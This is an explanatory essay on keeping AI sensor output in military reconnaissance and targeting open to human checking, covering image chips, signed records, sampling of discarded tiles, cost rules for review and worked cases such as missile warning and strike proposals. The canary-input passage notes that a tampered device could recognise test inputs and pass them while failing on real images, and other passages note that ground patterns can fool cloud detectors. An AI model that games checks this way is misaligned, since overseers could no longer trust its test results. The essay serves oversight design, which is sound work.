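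The need for speed is the strongest argument against requiring a person to check the data. If a patrol is under mortar fire and a drone's software reports the mortar's position, soldiers may die during the ten minutes it takes to check the report. Delay can also harm civilians if the same mortar is shelling a town. Checkers can also make mistakes, and someone near the end of a long shift may reject a correct report or approve a false one. The law allows for these problems because it requires only feasible checks, and what is feasible depends on the time available.

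The reply is much weaker for a building that has stood in the same place for years, and it cannot justify a habit of never looking. It also concerns only when to act, so it has no bearing on whether to keep the image. A drone can report the mortar at once and store the picture that led to the report. Someone can then look at the picture before the next strike, or afterwards if the first one went wrong.

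## Ways to keep sensor data open to human checking

People can check a sensor that does its own analysis in several ways. For example, the sensor can send its report immediately and keep the image for later. Each method catches some kinds of error and misses others, and most use little radio bandwidth.

### Image chips with every report

The simplest design attaches an image chip to each detection record. For an average scene of the kind Goudemant and colleagues studied, a satellite with a 30 Mbit/s downlink could send the chips in ten seconds. Over a quarter of that data showed only false alarms, but sending it is useful because an analyst has to see a false alarm to reject it.

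Chips leave out context. A tight crop of the school building in Minab, for example, could have left out the play area and the separate entrances. Wider chips show more but quickly add data. With the team's 32-pixel margin, a vehicle 30 pixels long needs a chip 94 pixels on a side. A 128-pixel margin would show roughly 40 to 90 metres of ground around the vehicle, but the chip would have nine times as many pixels. Sending the tight chip at full quality, plus the wider view at a quarter of its width and height, takes about 60 per cent more data than the tight chip alone.

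People checking a sensor's answer sometimes need video rather than a still image. Fang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, describe a system that monitors salmon at 18 river sites with no mains power and sends the smallest file that lets an expert check its answer. A few still frames are enough to identify a species, but the expert needs video to see whether the fish are swimming upstream. Similarly, an image chip can show a truck but not whether men are unloading it.

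On a 12 kbit/s link, one uncompressed 128-pixel image chip takes 33 seconds to send, and jamming can stop the transfer. The sensor can send its records first and the chips when the link recovers, as long as the display marks every record whose chip has not arrived.

### Storing the originals and calling them back

An analyst needs the original image to look for something the software missed. Storing it on a drone is fairly cheap. *Low-Bandwidth Self-Improving Transmission of Rare Training Data* (George, Turki and colleagues, 2023) puts the output of a 4K video camera at 30 Mbit/s. At that rate, a 24-hour flight produces 324 gigabytes, and a four-terabyte disk holds 12 days of video.

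Satellites have less room, and an analyst's request has to wait until the satellite passes over a ground station. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Resource-efficient In-orbit Detection of Earth Objects* that a six-minute pass at 100 Mbit/s could deliver 4.39 gigabytes, but say that real links reach only 30 to 50 Mbit/s. At 30 Mbit/s, one of Goudemant's average scenes would take nearly the whole pass. A single tile would take just over a second, so an analyst who can specify the location can have the picture soon after contact begins. Goudemant and colleagues suggest sending the detection list first, over a slow link that is often available, and fuller images later, possibly on request.

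Recall depends on someone having a reason to ask for the data, and a report of an empty road gives them none. Software can make some of these requests automatically. Sturzinger and Satyanarayanan's *Beyond Federated Learning* proposes drones that save everything they record, so that an improved detector can recheck tiles that an earlier version rejected.

If the enemy shoots down the drone, the stored images are lost too, and drones that fly over the best-defended targets are the most likely to be shot down. Sturzinger and Satyanarayanan also expect that the need to resist jamming and avoid detection may severely limit a drone's radio link. Their experiments assume 50 kbit/s back to base and 1 Mbit/s between drones. Over the faster link, a drone could copy an uncompressed chip to its neighbours in less than half a second, so the chips would survive its loss, but it could not copy its video.

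### Alerts for unfamiliar scenes

If the sensor sent an alert when a scene was unlike its training data, an analyst would have a reason to recall the image. The alert needs only a few bytes and is most useful when the software detects nothing.

One common method compares the network's internal values for a new image with those for its training images and raises an alert if they differ greatly. ATLAS uses two other signals. A small program sorts each clip by viewing conditions, such as clear water, murky water, low light or glare, using simple measures like contrast and blur. A language model then scores how likely an expert is to want the clip and estimates how far off that score will be. If the score is 0.9 and the expert rejects the clip, the score was off by 0.9. Fang and colleagues refined the model on 1,000 clips that experts had reviewed, penalizing it more the further its estimated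 error was from the real one. A high error estimate typically means unfamiliar conditions, such as a new site.

They give no figures for how closely the estimates matched the real errors. Simple image measures can also miss differences that matter to a detector. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's drone tests, an alert based on contrast would have treated smoke and dust alike, although the dust hid far more people from one detector. A zebra-striped truck is even harder to flag with these measures, because it fills too few pixels to make the whole scene look unusual.

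### Referring doubtful cases to a person

Software can also refer a single detection to a person when its score is neither high nor low. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues tested a version of this called TargetFuse, in which the second checker was a larger detector on the ground instead of a person. TargetFuse accepts the satellite's count for tiles with high scores, discards tiles with low scores and sends down the rest. In simulations with three public image sets and no limit on the downlink, its counting error was on average 3.4 times lower than that of the onboard software alone.

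Goudemant's figures give a rough idea of how many missed ships a person might recover. Suppose a satellite automatically reports every ship scored above 0.30 and sends an analyst the chips scored between 0.10 and 0.30. The software misses 24 per cent of the ships at the higher threshold and 17 per cent at the lower one, so the analyst could recover up to 7 per cent, or about 24 of the 349 ships in an average scene, from roughly 7 megabytes of extra chips. The other 59 missed ships would still be missing, because they scored below 0.10 or the software did not find them at all.

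Referring only low-scoring detections to an analyst doesn't catch mistakes that score high. The Air Force's overconfident missile detector, for example, would have referred few of its errors. A sensible design would therefore also send the analyst a small random sample of the high-scoring detections.

A very slow link is enough for some of this work. George and colleagues built Hawk, a system that starts with a weak detector trained on a few examples. It sends the most promising tiles to a distant person, who labels them, and uses the labels to train better detectors during the mission. The team tested it at 12 kbit/s on aerial images in which about one tile in a thousand contained a target. In the best result across all their tests, Hawk found 87 per cent as many targets as an imperfect comparison detector trained in advance on the same images, fully labelled.

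In a later experiment, Sturzinger and Satyanarayanan used Hawk on seven computers standing in for drones. One of the "threats" was swimming pools, which nobody was trying to hide. The detectors' score, on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects both misses and false alarms, rose from 0.002 to 0.82 in 52 minutes.

### Signed records

A chip is weak evidence if nobody knows which sensor and software produced it. A signed record can identify both. The sensor uses a secret key to compute a digital signature, a code based on the record's contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has changed even one character of the record.

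A useful record would list the sensor, time, model version, detection threshold and camera settings. It would also include a hash, a short fingerprint of the original image, so that an analyst who retrieves the image later can confirm that nobody has replaced it. Adding a 32-byte hash and a common type of 64-byte signature would roughly double the size of a 100-byte record, which would still be far smaller than an image chip.

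Signed records reveal forged reports, swapped images and ordinary mistakes, such as a drone that missed an update or a threshold that someone raised and forgot about. The record should include the camera settings because a detector can lose accuracy when they differ from those used for its training images. Warden and colleagues cite shutter time, white balance and field of view as examples, and recommend measuring accuracy again on the final hardware.

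Oesch and colleagues want every device to have an approved list of its model, image-preparation steps, supporting software and permitted versions. But they warn that a hash from an untrusted program proves little, and that finding the right model in a device's memory does not prove that the device used it for a later detection. The word "truck" can also carry a valid signature when there was no truck, because the signature shows only where the word came from.

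Sensors that are out of contact are a harder problem because nobody can verify them. Oesch and colleagues think owners should set rules for what a device may keep doing while it can't be verified, since taking a healthy drone out of service can do as much harm as an attack.

### Looking through the discarded images

These designs can expose particular errors, but they do not measure how often the software misses something. People can estimate that rate directly by checking a random sample of discarded tiles.

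Suppose a fraction p of the discarded tiles contains a missed object, and an analyst views n tiles chosen at random. The chance of finding no miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to methods in medical research, applies it to trials in which no patient had a side effect, and warns that such a result does not prove the treatment is harmless.

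| Tiles viewed, with no miss found | Upper bound on discarded tiles containing a miss | Viewing time at 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 25 minutes |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 417 hours |

Small samples work well when misses are common. If a satellite sent only the tiles with detections from Goudemant's crowded scenes, roughly one in 40 discarded tiles would contain a missed vessel. An analyst who viewed 100 discarded tiles would typically find two or three. With little effort, an analyst viewing 300 tiles a day could also discover that a detector had stopped working over a busy road.

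Viewing a random sample of discarded tiles is impractical for rare objects. In the launcher example, one in every 100,000 discarded tiles held a missed launcher, and establishing a bound that low takes 300,000 tiles with no missed launchers. One analyst would need more than ten working weeks to view them, and a satellite would need over 600 passes at 50 Mbit/s to send them uncompressed. The sample would probably fail to establish the bound, because at that frequency it would contain three missed launchers on average. The bound also assumes that the analyst recognises every missed object. If they recognise only 84 per cent, it rises from 3/n to about 3.6/n.

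Viewing the highest-scoring discards is much more efficient. In the launcher example, the 9,000 or so tiles just below the middle threshold contain seven of the ten missed launchers, and one person could view them in twelve and a half hours. But this method cannot establish an upper limit on the total number of misses, because a good disguise may reduce a launcher's score almost to zero.

ATLAS combines random and targeted checks. It reserves a fixed share of each upload for what Fang and colleagues call sentinel clips. It picks some at random within each type of viewing condition and others because their scores are uncertain, so experts also see clips that the software rated low. A military designer could copy this, but an audit of misses has to draw on everything the sensor recorded. In ATLAS, a motion detector first selects the clips, so footage in which it detected no movement can never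 become a sentinel clip.

### Test targets

Known test targets require far fewer images, because every image contains something the software could miss. If an army parks vehicles in 300 places where the sensor will pass and the software reports every one, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the miss rate for targets like those. One miss would raise that bound to about 1.6 per cent, and two to 2.1 per cent.

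These percentages are shares of the targets, whereas the bounds in the table are shares of the discarded tiles. In the launcher example, the software missed 10 per cent of the launchers, but only 0.001 per cent of the tiles it discarded contained one.

The tests also have to be independent. Three hundred passes over the same truck on one sunny afternoon provide much less evidence than one pass over each of 300 trucks in different places and weather.

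A less demanding method is to feed the software stored images with known answers, which Oesch and colleagues call canary inputs. These can expose a corrupted or replaced model, but they bypass the lens, so they will not reveal mud on it. A tampered device might also recognise the canaries and answer them correctly while failing on real images. If an enemy has already extracted the model, the correct answers are no longer secret.

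The larger problem with both methods is that the test targets may not resemble the enemy's. Good results on an army's own trucks in the open are weak evidence of performance on foreign trucks under nets. Testers can use captured vehicles and copy new camouflage as it appears, but the enemy can repaint a truck in an afternoon, so the test targets can quickly become outdated.

### Displays and training

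Hart recommends visual analytics, which uses displays that let analysts examine how the software reached its results instead of just reading its output. An analyst chooses how to view the data, tests hypotheses against it and adjusts the underlying analysis. For example, they might lower the threshold for one stretch of road and see twenty faint detections appear in a line, which would be more informative than any single score. The sensor would have to send its low-scoring detections too, but each takes only 65 bits in Goudemant's design, so there would usually be enough bandwidth.

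She also suggests semantic interaction, in which software infers an analyst's interests from routine actions, such as highlighting or copying, and adjusts its model accordingly. This could save time, but if an analyst highlights tanks all week, the software may show more tanks and less of everything else, including things the analyst did not know to look for. She does not discuss this risk.

Hart cites the Boeing 737 Max, which had two fatal accidents in 2018 and 2019, as a warning about poor design. Its automated flight software was too difficult for pilots to override once it had triggered. Hart wants designers to model people's behaviour as well as the machine's, so that they find such problems before an emergency occurs.

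She proposes building lessons into the system so that analysts learn its strengths and limitations as they use it. She thinks most analysts would gain more from learning how computer models work than from learning to code, and that the worst approach would be to rely on just-in-time training to fill gaps in their knowledge. She also wants the Air Force to agree on test standards with the people who will use the software.

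Hart did not test these proposals, and there seems to be no published trial showing that either the displays or the training help military analysts catch more errors. The Pentagon's Smart Sensor project, which aimed to fit existing drones with an autonomous "brain", did consult users. A June 2022 poster from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab describes visits to groups totalling 83 people, including pilots, sensor operators and analysts. The designers added features meant to help users notice the machine's errors and step in. They also introduced a "competency measure", which adjusts the usual confidence score for how much training the software has had on the task. This measure could warn an analyst when a detector trained in the desert is used in a forest. The poster gives no results.

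The closest measured result comes from the salmon study. Experts who review ATLAS clips can add comments such as "debris drift" or "glare band", which the system uses to score later clips. In replays of recorded data, its choice of clips agreed with the experts' judgement 87.4 per cent of the time with this feedback and 83.8 per cent without it. The feedback also increased the share of time the equipment stayed running by an average of 4.8 percentage points, partly because the system used less energy sending useless clips. Fang and colleagues removed all the expert feedback at once, so the test does not show how much the sentinel clips contributed.

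Arthur and colleagues call for continuously evaluating analysts and software together, measuring each part and the decisions they produce. A first trial of Hart's ideas would not be expensive. Researchers could give two groups of analysts the same reports containing planted errors, give only one group the new display or training, and count the errors each group catches. Both groups would need their normal workload, because workload affects how much people check.

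## How to decide when a person must view the sensor output

Reviewing image chips, stored originals and samples of discarded tiles takes time, so an armed force has to choose which reports people should spend it on. Hart wanted leaders to make that choice carefully but gave them no test. The closest thing to one appeared four years earlier, in a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. *On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems* (Schaffner, 2016) describes two traits of operations that need relatively few people.

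### Schaffner's proposal

One trait is that the sensor can collect useful data without much real-time feedback. A fixed antenna that records the same radio frequencies all day needs almost none, but a drone needs a lot because it moves and its commander may change its job mid-flight. Someone has to interpret the video while the drone is still there to keep the camera on the right thing. Schaffner thought this ruled out replacing the crew, because he considered such feedback in open surroundings "a uniquely human skill".

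The other trait is a high Understanding-to-Data Ratio (UDR), a qualitative measure of how well a small amount of specific data answers a well-defined question. Schaffner modelled it on the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares a signal with the background noise. UDR describes an operation (a system doing a particular job in a particular setting), so the same camera can have a high UDR in one job and a low one in another.

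"Understanding" here mostly means how well people have defined what they want to find out. Someone who asks whether there is a vehicle at a location understands the problem better than someone who wants "to know what's going on" there. "Data" means the amount and variety of what the sensor collects. Collecting more data lowers the UDR unless it also improves people's understanding of the problem. Schaffner expected this to surprise anyone who sees automation as the answer to "big data".

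His lists of traits pair up roughly as follows.

| | High UDR | Low UDR |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and targets | Few and clearly defined | Unlimited, vague and changing |
| Meaning of the data | Assumed in advance | Open to question |
| Purpose | To choose among a few outcomes | To explore and explain |
| Data | Limited and specific | Large, such as streaming video |
| Setting | Limited and specific | Varied |

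Schaffner's main military example of high UDR is the missile interceptor. A few radar returns are enough to launch one, because its designers know what kind of target to expect and what the target's approach means. His low-UDR example is a drone that films different parts of the world. Its users want to recognise almost any object or event, and often cannot name the target beforehand. Schaffner concluded that people were essential to that work.

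### A guard, a camera and a window switch

Schaffner applied the idea to a household choosing a security system. A full-time guard needs only a vague instruction to keep an eye on the place. The guard can let in a plumber, ask the neighbours about something odd, or report that a car stood across the street from ten until two. This arrangement has the lowest UDR because the question is open and the guard takes in everything a person can see, hear and smell.

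An owner of video cameras who wants an alert when a parcel arrives must first decide where it might be left, whether at the front door, at the side door or in the mailbox, and point a camera at each place. Training software to recognise parcels is worthwhile only after that. An alert for any movement is much easier to set up, but the owner soon has to sort through pictures to find the ones that matter.

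Switches on doors and windows have the highest UDR. They can detect only a few events, such as someone opening the bedroom window, but they are reliable enough to trigger an automatic call to the emergency services. The owner defines the problem in advance by choosing which windows get a switch.

Schaffner thought an owner who can't say what to look for may be better off with a guard. He argued more broadly that human involvement, adaptability and awareness of the situation rise and fall together, so a buyer who removes people should expect to lose some adaptability and awareness. He also warned that partly automated systems need more design work to support their users, who have to keep track of what the machine is doing.

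### Which parts of the proposal survive

The predictions about AI have held up worst. Schaffner wrote that AI could not begin to make sense of human activity in open-ended settings, and would not "for the foreseeable future". He also thought real-time feedback needed a person. In July 2025, the CogniSAT-6 satellite tilted its camera to look about 500 kilometres ahead, identified the clouds and chose where to point the camera for a clear view. According to NASA JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025), this took 60 to 90 seconds and involved no people.

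That test concerned a narrow question, whether cloud blocked the view, so it contradicts Schaffner's claim about feedback more than his claim about open-ended problems. But software can now attempt open-ended problems too. Models that handle both images and language, like the one on the YAM-9 satellite, can accept questions nobody had thought of before launch.

Software that answers vague questions is still hard to test. An army can park 300 vehicles in different places and count how many a detector misses. It can't count wrong answers to "what is going on here?" in the same way, because two good analysts might disagree about the right answer. UDR is therefore still useful as a rough guide to whether anyone can measure a system's errors, though it no longer marks the limit of what software can do.

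The data half of the ratio is less useful. Goudemant's detector searched 290-million-pixel scenes for ships in under six seconds, and adding data from a second type of sensor can make a report more reliable. Schaffner's exception for data that improves understanding might cover the second sensor, but then the ratio depends mainly on the question.

Schaffner acknowledged that understanding is hard to measure, and UDR has no numerical scale. Two officials could rank the same border patrol differently, depending on whether they thought its job was to detect people crossing or to work out who was planning to cross.

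A more serious omission is the harm an error would do. The Soviet warning system of 1983 had most of the high-UDR traits, including one main question to answer and a specific kind of infrared signal to detect, yet its false alarm could have contributed to a nuclear war. The Patriot batteries of 2003 belonged to Schaffner's model category, but they operated among thousands of friendly flights, so their setting was less limited than it seemed. High-UDR systems also depend on assumptions that an opponent can exploit, as when a burglar avoids tripping a window switch by cutting the glass instead of opening the window.

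The advice to judge the operation instead of the sensor still holds, as does the warning that defining the question may take more work than automating the answer. Requiring a programme manager to write the question down before buying anything would be useful.

### Six questions

At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa also argued for looking beyond how autonomous a system is. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that he wanted policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Those questions help in choosing a system. Six others help in deciding whether a person should look at its sensor output:

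1. How narrow is the task?
2. How bad would an error be, and could anyone reverse it?
3. Would an enemy gain by deceiving the sensor?
4. How current is the information?
5. Is there time to look?
6. Would a person catch the error?

A task is narrow enough for software to do without human review only if people can agree on what counts as a correct answer and have tested the software in similar conditions. Deciding whether a tile contains a ship usually qualifies, but deciding whether the ship is behaving suspiciously qualifies only if someone has defined "suspiciously" as, say, stopping for more than an hour inside a marked area.

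How serious an error is depends on how people use the report. A satellite that skips a clear view of farmland can usually photograph the land again, but nobody can reverse a strike. Lieutenant General Michelle Bredenkamp, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in May 2026 that people would remain in the loop "on decisions that matter the most", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). Her predecessor's list of targeting, warning and navigation is a fair start, but a report's use can change, so anyone who reuses a report should ask the six questions again.

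Deception matters because a test measures how often software fails by accident, while an enemy who finds a disguise that works will use it on every truck. A human reviewer can then be valuable even with a worse average score than the software, if the two make different mistakes.

The age of a report determines what kind of check is useful. A mobile launcher's position may be out of date after 20 minutes, while a building's use may stay the same for decades or change within a year. If the image is too old, the reviewer needs a new image more than another look at the old one.

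How much time a reviewer has depends partly on staffing. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian AI governance researcher, told the hearing that someone supervising several systems may lack the time or information to challenge a recommendation. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. One way to test a review procedure is to divide the reviewers' working time by the number of reports and ask whether a reviewer could spot a planted error in that time.

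Even with enough time, a reviewer may miss the error. Cook lists four known problems in people who supervise automation. They neglect ambiguity, invent causes to connect scraps of information, accept the computer's suggestions uncritically and forget about missing evidence. He thinks each played some part in the Patriot shootdowns. Some errors also can't be seen in the data, such as confusing water with explosives in identical containers. If a person could not catch the likely error, the money is better spent on a different sensor.

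### Putting numbers on a review

The following rule is this reference's own illustration and does not come from military doctrine. It applies to a single report that someone will act on unless a reviewer rejects it. Review pays when:

p·q·H − (1 − p)·r·M > cost of delay and labour

Here p is the chance that the report is wrong, q is the chance that review catches a wrong report, and H is the harm avoided by catching it. The second term covers the reviewer's mistakes, where r is the chance that review rejects a correct report and M is the harm of that rejection.

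Suppose that 2 per cent of reports are wrong, review catches 70 per cent of those, and it rejects 5 per cent of the correct ones. Let H be 1,000 units and M be 100:

(0.02 × 0.7 × 1,000) − (0.98 × 0.05 × 100) = 14 − 4.9 = 9.1

If a unit is one minute of an analyst's time, review is worthwhile as long as it takes less than about nine minutes and the delay does no harm. A 30-second look would have a net benefit of 8.6 units. A ten-minute comparison with older images that caught 95 per cent of the errors would have a net benefit of only 4.1. But if a wrong report did ten times as much harm, the longer check would be better, with a net benefit of 175 compared with 135.

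Review can also do more harm than good. If the likely error is a convincing decoy and q is only 0.1, the reviewer would rarely catch the decoy but would still reject some real launchers. The result is 2 − 4.9 = −2.9, a loss even before counting the analyst's time. At the original q of 0.7, review would do net harm if fewer than about 0.7 per cent of reports were wrong, even if it took no analyst time.

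Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used a similar expected-value calculation to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It requires the miss and false-alarm rates of both the person and the machine, the benefits and harms of their decisions, and how common failures are.

In a closer parallel, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied software that predicts whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. They assumed that missing a warm day is 100 times as bad as having an expert review a prediction, and that a false alarm is three times as bad. If the expert is always right, a prediction of "safe" should be reviewed when its chance of being wrong is above 1 per cent, and a prediction of "warm" when that chance is above 33 per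 cent.

The same reasoning suggests that when misses do the most harm, people should distrust a sensor more when it reports nothing than when it raises an alarm. But sensors report nothing much more often. In the launcher example, only one discarded tile in 100,000 contained a launcher, so reviewing each one would rarely be worth the effort. Reviewing a sample is still worthwhile because it helps people estimate p.

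Yu and colleagues also derive that, if the aim is just to make fewer mistakes, review helps only when the reviewer is more accurate than the software on the cases it covers. The rule above gives the same result when H equals M and the reviewer is equally accurate on right and wrong reports. An analyst who is right 84 per cent of the time would then make things worse by checking software that is right 98 per cent of the time. If H were ten times M, the same analyst would produce a small gain of 1.1 units.

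Their experiments also give a reason to keep the rule simple. On the familiar river, a system that combined six kinds of warning sign cost 0.567 units a day, while a simple rule based on the software's confidence cost 0.416. At ten unfamiliar river stations, the six-signal system sent every case to the expert. This policy had the lowest cost at eight of them, but that result assumes the experts were always right and could review every case. An army that plans to rely on human review in unfamiliar conditions would need a large reserve of good analysts.

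When there are more reports than people can review, the most doubtful ones are not always the best place to start. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ways to choose which fifth of 720 language model answers to check, when half the answers were wrong. They ranked each answer by multiplying the chance that it was wrong by how easily someone could correct it and how much the error mattered, then dividing by the effort of reviewing it. Ranking by risk alone found almost as many wrong answers, but the available evidence could correct only about 43 of them, compared with 102 under the fuller ranking.

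The study used fixed rules to determine which errors counted as correctable and involved no human reviewers, so the size of the gain may differ for images. Still, an analyst with ten minutes left would probably make better use of them by opening doubtful chips that are sharp enough to judge than by studying the blurriest one.

The main weakness of all these calculations is that they depend on uncertain numbers. Few armed forces know p for the conditions they are about to fight in, and an enemy can change it overnight. Trials with planted errors could measure q and r, but H and M will still depend partly on judgement. The rule is most useful for finding which number would have to change to alter the decision.

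### When the law requires a check anyway

The rule is based on averages over many similar reports, but the duty to verify under Article 57 applies to the particular target a commander is about to attack. The commander can't skip an easy check just because such checks aren't worthwhile on average, or ignore a specific doubt just because the software's general error rate is low.

Some of the harms also have no agreed value. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Cook points out that software can estimate the civilian damage but there is no objective way to calculate the advantage. He describes a proposal to leave that moral judgement to a person. A person who has only a detection record may not have enough information to make it.

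States must also investigate attacks that may have been unlawful, and Cook notes that this requires a traceable decision. That is a reason to store the image even when there is no time to review it before acting. A glance at the image does not always satisfy the law. If the person could not recognise the likely error, a low or negative result from the rule is a reason to seek a better check, such as another sensor, before attacking.

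### Five tasks

The table applies the questions to typical versions of five tasks. "On request" means the output stays available, but nobody has to look at it unless a user asks.

| Task | Is it narrow? | Main harm | Would a person catch an error? | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding cloudy images | Yes | A lost photograph | Usually, from a small picture | On request |
| Counting ships | Mostly | A misleading total | Usually, if the image still exists | Sampled |
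| Missile defence warning | Yes | Deaths if a real warning is late | Rarely, from radar returns | None before the warning |
| Interpreting behaviour over time | No | Treating harmless people as hostile | Sometimes | Mandatory |
| Proposing a strike target | Sometimes | Deaths that nobody can reverse | Often, with a current image | Mandatory |

#### Discarding cloudy images

Clouds cover about two-thirds of the Earth at any moment. *Adaptive and Robust Image Processing on CubeSats* (2025) describes finding cloudy images as one of the most common uses of AI in orbit, and reports that it can reduce the number of images sent to Earth by up to about 67 per cent. *Lightweight Cloud Masking Models for On-Board Inference in Hyperspectral Imaging* (2025) reports 92 per cent accuracy for CloudScout, a well-known onboard cloud detector.

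Cloud detectors still discard some useful images. In *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, Du, Law and colleagues (2021) built a version of CloudScout with a false-positive rate of 2.46 per cent. If a third of 1,000 images were clear, it would discard about eight clear images. *Clear-Weighted Bit Allocation for Satellite Downlinks* (2026) points out that correct decisions can also lose clear ground. If a satellite discards every image that is more than 70 per cent cloud, nearly 30 per cent of a discarded image may be clear.

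Review on request suits this task because users know where the satellite flew and can easily notice when an image of a place they care about is missing. The satellite could send a thumbnail of every image it discards. Shrinking one of Goudemant's scenes to a fiftieth of its width and height would leave about half a megabyte, which a 30 Mbit/s link could send in a seventh of a second. The user could then see whether the clouds were real and, if not, ask for another photograph.

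Software can also do some of the checking. *Revisiting-Aware In-Orbit Edge Computing for Earth Observation* (2026) proposes a check that runs when several recent images of the same place have all been labelled cloudy. The satellite compares images from different passes, because clouds change between passes while the ground mostly stays the same.

If an enemy wants to hide a place, such as a naval base, an operator should either look at every discarded thumbnail or turn the filter off. Du and colleagues showed in simulation that a pattern on the ground could make a detector label a clear scene cloudy, although they did not test it outdoors. New conditions, such as a snowy region missing from the training data, would justify checking a random sample of the discarded thumbnails. *Orbit-AWARE* (2026) warns that unreliable filtering can also remove the evidence that people on the ground need to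 maintain the model.

#### Counting ships

A monthly count of ships in a port can be useful despite individual mistakes if analysts know roughly what share of ships the software misses. Suppose it misses 24 per cent, as Goudemant's detector did at the higher threshold. If analysts confirm 760 of the reported ships, the true total is about 1,000. But if bad weather raises the miss rate to 40 per cent, the count falls to 600 even though the number of ships in the port hasn't changed.

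Sampling can reveal that change. In Goudemant's crowded scenes, about one discarded tile in 40 held a missed vessel, so an analyst who viewed 4,000 would find about 100. This would take five and a half hours, and the analyst could then estimate the number of missed vessels in discarded tiles to within about 10 per cent. The threshold should favour false alarms over misses, which is why Goudemant and colleagues used 0.10 for their estimates.

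People can check a sample of the images a satellite rejects only if the satellite keeps some of them. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) proposes a small satellite that would immediately overwrite every image without a detection above its threshold, leaving none to check. Keeping one rejected image in a hundred, chosen at random, would fix this and take little storage.

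If a navy is looking for one particular warship, a person should examine every image chip that could show it, not just a sample, because Goudemant's detector assigned the wrong type to about one vessel in seven. People should also review a count more closely if commanders will treat a low number as proof that a fleet has stayed in port.

#### Missile defence warning

When a radar detects an incoming missile, the warning should go out without waiting for anyone to examine the raw returns. There may be less than a minute, and few people could interpret the returns anyway. Suppose that half of the alarms are false, a needless trip to the shelter costs 10 units and ignoring a real alarm costs 1,000. With q and r as before, review gives:

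(0.5 × 0.7 × 10) − (0.5 × 0.05 × 1,000) = 3.5 − 25 = −21.5

Waiting for a person to view the sensor output would make the result worse. Engineers should still store the data and study false alarms afterwards, because people will eventually stop going to the shelter if there are too many of them.

This answer covers only the warning. Firing an interceptor can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft or the passengers of an airliner. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after an automated system had indicated a threat. Cook compares this incident with the Patriot shootdowns. When there are many aircraft and few missiles in the sky, operators should have to check an identification signal, another radar or the air-traffic picture before firing, if there is time. During a mass missile attack, they may only have time to supervise the system and stop it if something looks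 wrong.

Retaliation calls for mandatory human review and confirmation from a different type of sensor, even though the same alert may also prompt less serious responses that don't. Petrov's doubts in 1983 came mostly from outside the satellite data, so showing an officer the infrared picture would not be enough.

#### Interpreting behaviour over time

People should view the footage before anyone reports that a person's behaviour is hostile. In the camp scenario in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, for example, the software detects with high confidence that a group of people is moving nearby, but it can't clearly classify what they are doing. It gives "playing" and "running" similar scores, and "digging" a somewhat lower one. The officer turns a close-up camera on the group and sees children at play. The system then recommends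 that local police escort them away.

A report of only "digging near the perimeter" might have led guards to expect a buried bomb. The close-up view shows the difference, which was not visible for the containers in Kabul. When the judgement is about hostile intent, someone other than the original analyst should therefore look for an innocent explanation and list what the video cannot show. The reviewer also needs footage from earlier days, because a man waiting in his car outside a compound may do so every Friday.

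Mandatory review can be slow over a weak radio link. A 30-second clip recorded at 5 Mbit/s would take 50 minutes to send at 50 kbit/s. The sensor can still report immediately that four people are moving near the fence, as long as the report leaves out any claim about what they intend. Guards can then raise their alert level while they wait for a clip or send someone to look.

Schaffner's parcel example suggests that less review would be enough when the task doesn't require interpreting behaviour. If a commander needs to know only whether any vehicle crossed a line between midnight and dawn, people should need to review only a sample of the output. Software might also be given more independence on broader questions, but only after it has been tested on cases where investigators later established what the observed people were doing.

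#### Proposing a strike target

A person should examine a current image, with its date and surroundings, before software or an analyst proposes a building or vehicle as a target. In the same white paper, a chat-style assistant reports that an enemy armoured vehicle has stopped near a school and is not an eligible target. The assistant detects movement around the vehicle but cannot identify what is moving at that distance, so it recommends sending a drone. The drone's software then finds wounded soldiers, whom the law protects from attack.

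The example is imaginary, but the reason for the closer look is sound. The report of an "armoured vehicle" was accurate but left out the school and the wounded. Cook notes that the law has no definition of a civilian precise enough to program into a machine. The reviewer should therefore look for protected people and places as well as confirm the vehicle type. For a fixed building, the reviewer should also search maps and public records, because the school in Minab was listed online.

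In the same scenario, a second assistant reports that a hostile convoy has passed a certain point and become a valid target. The operator "verifies this and approves the target", but the white paper does not describe what the operator looks at. A real procedure should specify what the operator must view. Otherwise one officer may study live video while another only checks that the convoy's symbol has crossed a line on the map.

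Urgency can shorten the check. While a mortar is firing, a commander may only have time to compare the drone's report with a radar track of the shells. If the target is a radar that the sensor has identified by its signal, there may be no useful picture, and the commander must instead check a second source that could reveal a decoy transmitter or a hospital next door.
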